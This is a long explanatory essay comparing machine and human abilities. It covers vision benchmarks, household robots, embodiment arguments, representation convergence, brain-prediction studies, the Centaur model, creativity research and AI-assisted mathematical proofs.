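The history of computer vision fits the data explanation better. Recognising objects became much easier for machines around 2012 than it had been in 1988, once engineers had ImageNet's labelled photographs and faster chips. The evolutionary age of sight doesn't account for that change. The two explanations are compatible, though, because skills that evolved long ago are mostly unconscious, which may be why people have left so few descriptions of them.

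In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers leave these out because they find them uninteresting, and the tasks that remain are bound to show the pattern. He also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill that a machine could have without common sense. His objection is a good reason not to use the paradox to forecast which abilities machines will acquire next, but the particular gaps that researchers have measured remain.

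### Looking more than once

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) measured one of these gaps in *An Exam for Active Observers*. Their benchmark, ActiveVision, has 85 images, five for each of 17 kinds of task. In one kind, the solver has to follow a rope that winds across the picture and crosses itself, from a green "S" to the far end, and list the labelled points along the way. A person does this by moving their eyes along the rope, and can't easily replace the picture with a description in words. Other tasks involve counting tangled loops or finding small differences between two panels.

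Three people solved 96.1% of the tasks on average, taking about half a minute per task. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%. On the rope task, the people made no mistakes, while all six models got every answer wrong. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest multiplied the cost per image by nearly a hundred but increased accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%. The models did better as agents that could write and run their own image-processing code.

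| | Looking only | Writing code as well |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% |
| Three people | 96.1% | – |

The agents took 12 to 15 minutes per image and often failed to notice when their code went wrong. In an image of a hedge maze, one agent's program mistook a shadowed hedge for a path. The agent submitted the resulting route, although the mistake was easy to see in the picture it had just drawn.

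All three people scored above 94%. Three are too few to show how well people in general would do, but if the typical person did only half as well, they would still solve more than four times as many tasks as GPT-5.5. It is less certain why the models fail. Zhang and colleagues conclude that they fail because they don't keep returning to the image as they reason. But when the models had to trace a path, they usually went wrong within the first step or two, which would also happen if they processed the image too coarsely to follow a rope at all.

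The 10.6% may be out of date. Nobody seems to have published ActiveVision scores for GPT-6 Astra or later models, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in the summer of 2026.

### Robots in unfamiliar rooms

A robot also has to act on what it sees. Most recent progress comes from robot foundation models, large networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Engineers first train them on a broad mix of data, such as recordings of robots and videos of people, and then usually on particular chores.

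In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed what robots could do without human control in February 2026. Warehouse robots handled thousands of kinds of object with more than 99% reliability, because firms can arrange the warehouse around the robot. Homes were much harder. Folding laundry and tidying were the only household jobs for which developers had shown good evidence that robots' skills transferred to new homes and objects. They had shown robots doing only parts of cooking, with ingredients that people had already peeled and cut.

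The start-up Physical Intelligence claimed in 2025 that its model π0.5 could work in entirely new homes, but admitted that it was "far from perfect". According to Rivière and Denain, the model was trained on data from about 104 homes and often failed on the first try.

Its successor could do some things nobody had shown it. *π0.7* (2026) describes how Physical Intelligence asked a robot to put a sweet potato into an air fryer. In its own robot recordings, the company could find only two episodes involving an air fryer, and neither showed anyone loading one. The robot completed part of the job after a few false starts, and did much better when a person talked it through each step. A researcher quoted by BusinessGhana said that an early version of the experiment succeeded 5% of the time, and 95% after half an hour spent improving the explanation. Some of the robot's failures therefore came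 from poor instructions, but a person who coaches the robot supplies much of the plan.

The same model folded laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although its training included no laundry folding with those arms. It succeeded about as often as expert human operators controlling the arms by hand for the first time.

The robot maker Figure ran the largest published test in unfamiliar homes. In September 2026 it rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in humanoid robots running its model Helix 2.5. The robots had to put away 13 to 15 toys, make a bed or fold a towel, according to Tencent Technology's *Figure rented 30 homes to test its robots on housework*. A trial counted as a failure if the robot finished only part of the job or if a person had to step in for safety. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to ifanr's *Robots enter 30 unfamiliar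 homes for the first time* (2026).

Figure calls this "zero-shot", which usually means without any examples, but the robots had trained on all three chores elsewhere, and only the homes and objects were new. Almost any adult could do these chores in any of the 30 homes, so 56% is still far below the human level.

Figure also trained a second model with the same design and the same examples of the chores, but without the large collection of recordings of human behaviour on which Helix 2.5 had first trained. This model succeeded only 9% of the time. The result suggests that a shortage of data accounts for much of the difficulty described by Moravec's paradox, at least for these chores, although Figure ran the test itself and sells the robots. The company is trying to end the shortage by collecting about 35 minutes of new recordings every second, or nearly six years' worth a day.

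General-purpose models can now also direct robots. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected Astra to a humanoid robot with a small set of ready-made skills, such as walking to a place, picking something up and opening a drawer. In a kitchen it had not seen before, the robot gathered up coffee bags, threw away old cartons and fetched medicine from a drawer. The evidence is two videos, which the Chinese news site ifeng notes were heavily sped up.

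A model that responds safely to a written description of a situation can still act unsafely when it has to rely on a camera. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested five Claude models in everyday situations, first through written descriptions and then by having them control a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in the written tests. When they controlled the robot, they often misread their surroundings, and one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the figure is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a real home.

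### The coffee test

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed making coffee in a stranger's kitchen as a test for robots. The robot has to find the coffee, the mugs and the coffee machine, and figure out how the machine works. According to *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026), Wozniak predicted in 2007 that no robot would ever manage it.

No robot is known to have passed the test by December 2026, although several can make coffee. π0.7 makes espresso as well as a model trained specifically for that task, but its own training included robots making espresso. TechSpot watched Memo, a wheeled robot from Sunday Robotics, prepare an espresso in a kitchen in Mountain View, California. The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* describes a robot arm that makes coffee in a busy kitchen. None of these demonstrations was a trial in a series of strangers' homes.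 Videos of humanoid robots are also weak evidence. TechCentral.ie quotes Chris Matthieu of RealSense, a start-up that makes cameras for robots, as saying that most of the humanoids people see are remote-controlled or confined to specific chores.

Simulations suggest that robots are still far from matching people at physical work. *RoboCasa365* is a set of simulated kitchens in which researchers test robot models. One model, *ZimaBlue* (2026), succeeded in 78.1% of attempts at simple actions, such as opening a drawer, but in only 22% of attempts at preparing coffee, a job it had been trained to do. According to *RoboCasa365* (2026), when a different model failed at this job, it had often put the mug in the wrong place under the machine. Small errors add up in a job with many steps. A robot that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, will complete six steps in a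 row only 53% of the time.

Gunz reports that the median expert forecast for a machine passing a strict version of the coffee test is 2034, but doesn't name the survey. In that version, the machine must make coffee in three unfamiliar homes "without making any mistakes". Many people would fail this version if one of the homes had a complicated espresso machine.

### Does general intelligence need a body?

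A person paralysed from the neck down would fail the coffee test, which Goldfeder and colleagues cite as a reminder that language alone isn't enough for intelligence. A blind person couldn't solve the image problems in ActiveVision. Neither lacks general intelligence, so we can't draw a conclusion about a machine's intelligence from its clumsiness without an argument that connects intelligence with having a body.

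The best-known argument of this kind holds that concepts rest on action:

1. To understand a concept such as "cup" or "heavy" is partly to know what one can do with things and what would happen if one did it.
2. People learn this by moving around, handling things and noticing the results.
3. Abstract concepts build on physical ones, as when people talk about grasping a point or weighing the evidence.
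4. So a system that has never acted in the world can't fully understand either kind.

Some researchers apply the same idea to perception. Zhang and colleagues cite Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë's 2001 theory that seeing consists in mastering how the view changes as one moves.

The step to 4 is the weak point. Even if people learn about cups by handling them, there may be other ways to learn the same things. Helix 2.5 improved greatly by training on records of people's physical actions, before it had moved anything itself. In a passage quoted in the Daily Nous discussion, Chen and colleagues argue that having a model of the world requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. If a system can reliably predict which cups will spill, it has most of what premise 1 requires, however it learned. The knife experiment gives the other side some support, though,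 because the models' knowledge of what is safe was much less useful when they had to recognise the situation through a camera.

Chen and colleagues also give examples of minds without working bodies. Besides Stephen Hawking, they mention an alien who communicates only by radio and a brain kept alive in a vat, and say that people would call both intelligent. Will Conner replies that these examples may show intelligence without showing general intelligence, and that Hawking did have a body. He also rejects the charge that requiring a body is biased towards humans, since people who require one are often happy to call molluscs intelligent.

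The examples work better against the claim that a mind needs a body to *be* intelligent than against the claim that it needs one to *become* intelligent. Hawking walked and used his hands normally until early adulthood. Some people can move only their eyes after a brainstem stroke, yet still reason and hold conversations by blinking. These cases are strong evidence that a mind doesn't need a working body to stay intelligent, but they don't show that it could have developed without one. The alien and the brain in the vat don't show this either, unless we also imagine that neither ever had a body.

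Many children with severe spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease that weakens the muscles from infancy, never walk, but their intelligence is typically normal. So a child can become intelligent without crawling around and handling everything in reach. But these children can still see, hear and feel, and they can usually affect what happens around them, if only by getting an adult to do something. No one is known to have grown up with neither senses nor any way of acting, so human cases can't settle whether a mind could develop under those conditions.

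Language models come closer to that case, but they learned from text written by people with bodies, so they may have acquired second-hand some of what people learn from physical experience. Conner makes a weaker version of the objection. He suggests that general intelligence requires receiving feedback from an environment and adapting to it, which is possible without a body. An agent that sends an email, reads the reply and changes its plan already does this to some extent, even though its environment is entirely text.

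The remaining question is which tasks count as part of general intelligence. *Levels of AGI* leaves physical tasks out of its definition, so a machine could qualify as an AGI and still be unable to mend a tap. This is one reason plumbers may keep their jobs longer than programmers.

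## Whether machines and people work in similar ways

A machine can match people at a task without doing it the way people do. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and years of studying birds wouldn't help someone predict when a jet engine will fail. If a machine works much as a person does, it should tend to make mistakes in the same places, so its users can guess which answers to check. Psychologists could also test experiments on it before recruiting people. If it works differently, it could match people on average and still fail in places its users wouldn't think to check.

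An emulated brain would work like a brain because engineers had copied one. The designers of neural networks took little from the brain beyond the idea of simple connected units, so any deeper resemblance would have to come from training.

### Do large networks end up alike?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect machines and people to work in similar ways. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and usually gives similar inputs similar lists. The hypothesis is that as networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge on one statistical model of the world, even if one network is trained only on pictures and another only on text. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, much as the networks receive only pictures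 or text.

Nobody can compare the lists directly, because the tenth number in one network has nothing to do with the tenth in another. But researchers can check whether two networks agree on which items are alike. For each item, they find its k nearest neighbours in each network and calculate

agreement = (number of neighbours the two networks share) / k

The alignment score is the average over all items. Suppose a vision model processes three photographs, a language model processes their captions, and k = 1.

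| Photograph | Nearest by picture | Nearest by caption | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Dog | Dog | 1 |
| Dog | Cat | Cat | 1 |
| Car | Dog | Cat | 0 |

The score is 2/3. Guessing would give 1/2 on average, since each photograph has only two possible neighbours.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and k = 10, so guessing would score about 0.01. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16, and the researchers leave open whether that is strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment. They also found that language models arrange colours much as people perceive them, although the models were trained only on text.

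"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different neural networks come to represent the world in similar ways. Few representations work for many tasks, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to find the best option. Networks also tend to settle on simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. The paper proves that certain learners converge in an idealised world where every kind of observation carries the same information. It acknowledges that real observations carry different information. A caption leaves out most of a picture, and it is hard to photograph "I believe in the freedom of speech".

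### Testing the hypothesis again

Larger models can also score higher for reasons unrelated to the world. Their lists are longer, which on some measures produces more similarity by chance. They also have more layers, each with its own representation, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, so more layers give more chances of a high score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and counting only the similarity above what shuffling produced.

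The correlation between a model's language ability and its alignment with vision then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of overall layout, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) calls this convergence in structure rather than geometry. For example, two models could both place a cat closer to a dog than to a car, but differ on how much closer.

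In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse, and that 1,024 pictures are too few to reveal finer differences. In a small collection, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be any other car. Among millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. The score for one such pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million items and k stayed at 10.

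The great difficulty of picking the same ten items out of 15 million doesn't fully explain the drop, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections. Agreement between vision and language models held steady when the number of items compared (k) was always 1% of the collection. Ten out of 1,024 is about 1%, so the agreement that remained after Gröger and colleagues' correction is probably about broad categories.

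The tendency for more capable models to align more closely with vision has weakened too. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones, though better at reasoning, align less closely than the earlier trend predicted. The trend partly continues on tests closer to next-word prediction. More detailed captions raised alignment, but only up to 100 to 250 words.

### What would count as convergence

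Two systems can agree on broad categories and still work quite differently. Suppose every animal in a set of photographs stands on grass and every vehicle on tarmac. A network that looked only at the ground would group the pictures much like one that recognised cows and cars. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* uses simulations to show that such hidden patterns can produce high similarity scores. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly argues, on philosophical grounds, that a correlation can't settle what a representation is about.

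Evidence of convergence would be stronger if two systems agreed on fine distinctions, still agreed when an object appeared in an unusual setting, such as a cow on tarmac, and tended to make the same mistakes. So far, comparisons between vision and language models have shown only that they agree on categories. The same standards apply to comparisons between machines and people.

### Predicting brain activity

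To compare an LLM with a human brain, neuroscientists give the LLM and a person the same text. They record the person's brain activity and look for a weighted sum of the numbers inside the LLM that reproduces it. They then use the same weights to predict recordings they had set aside. The closer the predictions are to those recordings, the higher the LLM's "brain score".

In an influential 2021 study of 43 language models, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL accounted for all the explainable variation in one of three sets of brain recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better, which the researchers took as evidence that the brain works by prediction. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed all three sets in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (2026) and found a flaw in the method.

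Schrimpf and colleagues had set aside sentences at random for testing, so the model could be trained on one sentence from a passage and tested on the next. Brain activity changes slowly, so recordings made close together look alike partly for reasons unrelated to the text. Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that contained no information about language and treated sentences as similar if they were close together in time. It did about as well as GPT-2 XL, or better. When Hadidi and colleagues set aside whole passages instead, the baseline scored zero, while GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed significantly higher.

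Even then, a word's position and the rate at which words arrived predicted brain activity about as well as trained LLMs did. These two signals also fully explained the scores of untrained LLMs, which Schrimpf and colleagues had taken as a hint that the design of LLMs is itself brain-like. Hadidi and colleagues add that many other studies avoid these problems. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2026) found that the correlations between LLMs and brain activity survived several checks and depended on training with human language.

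Even a real correlation doesn't show that the brain and the model process language in the same way. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, used scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. The models, mostly versions of a fairly small one called BERT, predicted activity in many of the same brain regions in all three languages. But the choice of layer made little difference to the predictions, and representations that took account of context didn't consistently predict activity better than ones that gave each word the same numbers everywhere. The brain and the models may therefore share information about what words mean without combining the words in the same way.

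Other findings suggest more similarity. Hadidi and colleagues found that models that use context outperformed fixed word representations on all three sets of recordings. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) reports that the order of a model's layers matches the order of the brain's responses after each word, and that the match improves with larger models and longer contexts. Yang and colleagues could have missed this correspondence because they scanned only every two seconds, too slowly to follow the stages of understanding a word.

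The match between models and brains is poor on some subjects. According to *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*, GPT-2 XL was worst at predicting brain responses to parts of stories that involve social and emotional understanding or physical common sense. Extra training on those subjects improved its predictions, so part of the gap came from what the model had learned rather than how it works.

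### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, compared behaviour instead. They wrote out the records of 160 psychology experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then created Centaur by further training the open model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and what had happened so far.

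They scored each prediction with −log p, the penalty used in pretraining, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models psychologists had designed for particular experiments. These averages are equivalent to giving the actual choice a probability of 64% every time for Centaur, 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models. Centaur also beat Llama on experiments it wasn't trained on, including one that replaced the usual spaceships with magic carpets and one on logical reasoning.

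The cognitive scientist Russ Poldrack told The New York Times (2025) that no model before Centaur could do all these kinds of task "just like a human subject". Olivia Guest, who worked with van Rooij on the intractability proof, called prediction "a red herring" because Centaur's designers hadn't used a theory of how the mind works.

Her worry is reasonable, since some choices are easy to predict from habits such as pressing the same key twice. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four experiments, and Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four, including two where it was given only the sequence of keys. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* also attributes much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in people's earlier choices.

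Liu and Ding also replaced the instructions with an order to choose J every time, and Centaur still predicted people's real choices fairly well. They count this as a failure to understand the order. The result is weak evidence of that, because Centaur's task was to predict a person whose record plainly showed other choices. Centaur also predicted significantly better with the real instructions, so it made some use of them.

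A harder test is to let Centaur play by itself. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, gave it a game in which one option pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap halfway through. People change their choice within several turns of the swap. A program that repeats the last choice would predict most of a person's moves correctly, but playing alone, it would tend to stay with the losing option. In some runs, Centaur never adapted either. The original Llama predicted people's choices less well but adapted more clearly. On a card-sorting test outside its training, Centaur kept following old rules much more often than people do.

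Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play alone in a game about when to try unfamiliar options. It averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and the researchers reported that it explored about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues tested it on the same game and found that, unlike people, it didn't explore more when it had more turns left to benefit from what it learned. Players can earn similar totals with different strategies, so the second finding is better evidence of how Centaur plays.

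Whether Centaur's timing matches people's is also in dispute. Binz and colleagues found that people took longer to make choices that Centaur was less certain about. But the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that, in tests by Bowers and his colleagues, Centaur's reaction times and short-term memory differed considerably from people's.

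Binz and colleagues offer another sign that Centaur is specifically human-like. In a set of economic games, it correctly predicted 64% of people's responses but only 35% of an artificial player's. This difference may only reflect its training. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that the same method could model almost any behaviour with statistical regularities, human or not. If so, a version of Centaur trained on artificial players would predict those players instead, and Centaur's success in predicting people reveals little about how they think.

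### Do machines and people make the same mistakes?

Two systems can each get 80 out of 100 questions right and miss entirely different ones. Error consistency measures how far their mistakes coincide:

κ = (c − e) / (1 − e)

Here c is the share of questions that both get right or both get wrong, and e is the share expected by chance. If each is 80% accurate, both would be right by chance on 64 questions out of 100 and both wrong on 4, so e = 0.68. If they share 10 of their 20 mistakes, c is 0.80 and κ is 0.375. If they share all 20, κ is 1.

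In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues used this measure to compare people with networks that recognise objects in pictures. The networks made similar mistakes to one another, but their mistakes overlapped with people's only slightly more than expected by chance. Those networks are old, and the result doesn't cover LLMs. Newer tests also suggest differences, though they don't use κ. Models failed on the tangled ropes that people followed easily, and the order of the levers in the locked rooms affected some models' success but not people's.

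People and machines may still find the same problems hard. Across seven kinds of task, Andrea de Varda and colleagues found that people took longer on problems where reasoning models wrote more before answering. They saw this as strong alignment between the models' reasoning and people's. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, object that this assumes the correlations are causal. A long sum takes more work than a short one by almost any method, so two very different reasoners could slow down on the same problems.

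### Language and thought

Musser notes that some people with brain damage lose the ability to speak or understand words but can still do maths, play chess and compose music. Adults therefore don't need working language for these abilities, though language may have helped the patients acquire them.

Agüera y Arcas told Musser that LLMs are different because they have no clean separation between language and reasoning. That is plausible for a system that learned nearly everything by predicting text, but it hasn't been shown by experiment. To test it, researchers could disable the parts of an LLM that are most active in ordinary conversation and see whether it could still do maths or play chess. They would have to accept bare numbers and chess moves as answers, because an LLM that plays chess in text has to write its moves down, while a patient can move a bishop without being able to name it.

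If Agüera y Arcas is right, damaging an LLM's language ability should usually damage its reasoning too. Anyone who expected an LLM to break down the way a person does would then be wrong about which abilities survive.

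## Imagination and original ideas

Large language models learn mostly by predicting what people have written, so it is natural to doubt that they could have ideas nobody has written down. In the argument over general intelligence, imagination means forming ideas of things that don't yet exist and choosing which to pursue. It doesn't require mental pictures. Ed Catmull, who co-founded the animation studio Pixar, has aphantasia, the inability to form them.

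### Three kinds of creativity

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, whose book *The Creative Mind* appeared in 1990, called an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. An idea can be new to the person who has it without being new in history, as when a pupil works out Pythagoras's theorem alone. Boden described three ways of arriving at creative ideas.

Combining means joining familiar ideas from different places. Charles Darwin joined what he knew about variation among animals to Thomas Malthus's argument that populations outgrow their food. A machine did something similar in May 2026. The mathematician Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that essentially no arrangement beats a square grid. A general-purpose model that OpenAI was testing on a collection of his problems found a better one. The Decoder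 reports that the new arrangement gains roughly 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles, and that the model used tools from algebraic number theory instead of geometry.

Exploring means finding out what an existing set of rules allows, as Bach did when he wrote a prelude and fugue in every major and minor key. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve explores by having a language model propose changes to programs while other software keeps the versions that score best. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 and matched it in 36. One member of the team thought an expert could have found any one of these results in a few months.

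Transforming changes the rules themselves. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and obtained geometries in which the angles of a triangle don't add up to 180 degrees. Machine examples are rarer and easier to dispute. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had an evolutionary program connect transistors at random, keep the best circuits and vary them, in the hope of getting an oscillator, which produces a regular signal by itself. One circuit instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers and amplified them. Nobody had thought of a radio as a possible design, but it took people to recognise that the circuit was one. (Astra's shorthand in the ARC games was new as well, though it only recorded the rules of games that people had designed.)

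### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

Turing answered Ada Lovelace's objection that machines can't originate anything in 1950. He argued that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't come from what they were taught or from well-known general principles. He also rejected the weaker claim that a machine can never surprise us, saying that machines surprised him all the time, often because he had calculated carelessly. He thought people found this claim convincing because they assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it.

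Surprise is a low standard for originality, since a broken calculator can surprise its owner. Turing makes a much stronger point, that someone can know a set of rules without knowing everything that follows from them. The rules of arithmetic, for example, fit on a page, but mathematicians have spent centuries working out their consequences.

Lovelace's second clause also fails to describe current systems. OpenAI's engineers could not have written instructions for building the new arrangement of points, because nobody knew that it existed. They did order the model to look, but a supervisor who assigns a problem to a doctoral student does the same, and we still give the student credit for the solution.

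### Beliefs that run ahead of the data

Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg make the strongest recent case that imagination is distinctively human in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024). It goes roughly like this:

1. A language model learns from existing data and produces what those data make probable.
2. Important new ideas often contradict the data available when someone first has them.
3. People can hold such a belief anyway, because they have a theory of what would make it true. The theory tells them which experiments to run, and the experiments create new data.
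4. So people can produce genuinely new knowledge, and systems that predict from data can't.

Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. In 1903 the evidence was discouraging. The glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal had died in a crash, prominent scientists were sceptical, and in October a New York Times editorial guessed that a flying machine might take one to ten million years. Orville and Wilbur Wright flew in December. They had broken the problem down into lift, propulsion and steering, and when the published figures on lift seemed wrong, they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 wing shapes. Felin and Holweg call the gap between what the evidence supports and what a person believes a data–belief asymmetry. They also imagine Galileo consulting a language model trained on everything in print in 1633, which would have produced the answer that the Sun goes round the Earth.

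Premise 1 fairly described models that had only been pretrained, but it doesn't fit recent models. In October 2026, an OpenAI system disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which put a limit on how fast any program could solve certain logical puzzles. Yang (2026), in *OpenAI announces three major scientific breakthroughs*, notes that experts had long believed the hypothesis and that hundreds of papers assumed it. According to Quanta Magazine, another AI system found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist. A system that only repeated the prevailing opinion in its training text would have accepted both the hypothesis and the paper's claim. Reinforcement learning probably explains the difference, because it can reward a proof for being correct even when the conclusion is unpopular.

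As for premise 3, agents now run experiments too. Astra worked out the rules of the ARC games by running small experiments. The Wrights did far more, since they chose the problem themselves, paid for the work from their bicycle business and kept going for four years.

The flight example also leaves out people whose beliefs went beyond the data and were wrong. Inventors of perpetual-motion machines had theories and ran experiments too. The rare skill is choosing an improbable belief that turns out to be true, since holding one is easy. The argument therefore depends more on judgement than on whether a system learned from data, and experiments can compare the judgement of people and machines.

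### Comparing ideas

Psychologists often measure creativity with tests of divergent thinking, which ask for many different answers to an open question. Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini (2023) asked 256 people and three chatbots for creative uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots scored higher on average, but the best human answers matched or beat theirs. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, a much larger comparison by Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, used a test that asks for ten nouns as unrelated as possible. The score is the average distance in meaning between the words, so "cat, treaty, sulphur" scores higher than "cat, dog, hamster". GPT-4 beat the average of 100,000 people, but the more creative half of those people had a higher average than any of the models.

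Neither test measures whether an idea is good. Someone could learn in an afternoon to produce unrelated nouns without becoming more inventive at work.

Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) tested something closer to ordinary creative work by asking 293 people to write very short stories. Some worked alone, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. Six hundred readers then rated the stories. Access to one idea raised the ratings for novelty by 5.4% and access to five by 8.1%, and the least creative writers gained most. Each writer therefore had a reason to accept the help, but the stories written with AI ideas were about a tenth more similar to one another than those written without.

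Models also produce similar ideas when they work alone. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers were variations on time as a river or time as a weaver. Companies train models on overlapping text, and the people who rate answers during training tend to prefer familiar ones. Part of the sameness also comes from how people ask. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that asking a model for several answers, with a probability for each, made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse.

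Research proposals are a harder test, because other experts can judge them and then carry them out. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) had 49 researchers in language technology write proposals, while an AI system wrote others on the same topics. The experimenters put all the proposals into the same style, and 79 experts rated them without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 1 to 10, the human proposals averaged 4.84 for novelty and the machine's averaged 5.64. When a person chose the best of the machine's proposals, the average was 5.81. However, the machine often repeated itself, and only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it generated on each topic were distinct.

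The same team then recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned proposals, 24 from the machine and 19 from people. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which blind reviewers rated. Scores for the machine's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, which came out slightly ahead on several measures. A proposal can sound original but leave out the reason it won't work. If imagination includes choosing what to pursue, the second experiment matters more than the first, though it is small and concerns a system from 2024.

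### The proofs of autumn 2026

Machines have achieved their most impressive results in mathematics, and mathematicians are still working out how several recent ones were possible. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mathematicians had expected any proof to need new concepts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that this one needed none and relied instead on hidden connections between old ones. Some of its techniques were pioneered by the number theorists Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn. Dunn called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", which is close to Boden's definition of combining.

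The next result concerned the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991 to describe how waves focus. A wave can pile up into a very sharp peak, but the conjecture implies that it does so only briefly and is much less focused at a typical moment. People had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's models produced a proof for every dimension on 18 October, and the next day they produced a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. According to Yang, the key was a newly constructed differential equation that does not appear in the conjecture.

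Building a helper like this takes invention, even if it serves only one proof. People supplied the conjecture and the earlier cases, and they have taken on much of the follow-up work. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls the manuscripts a form of "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann had conjectured in 1859 that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line, which would mean the prime numbers stray very little from their expected frequency. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how several independent checkers accepted it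 and two other tools confirmed that it proves the right statement.

The independent guide *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides the argument into three steps:

1. Show that certain sums over the primes up to x stay below a limit that grows only slightly faster than √x, for every x in ranges that occur arbitrarily far along the number line.
2. Show that a zero to the right of Riemann's line would push the sums over that limit, so there is no such zero.
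3. Use a known symmetry, under which every zero on the left has a partner on the right, to rule out zeros on the left as well.

The second and third steps use well-understood methods, and nearly all the difficulty is in the first. Its idea comes from a method Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler version of the problem, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov counted the solutions of an equation by building a helper polynomial that has a zero, repeated many times, at each solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats. If each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most ten solutions.

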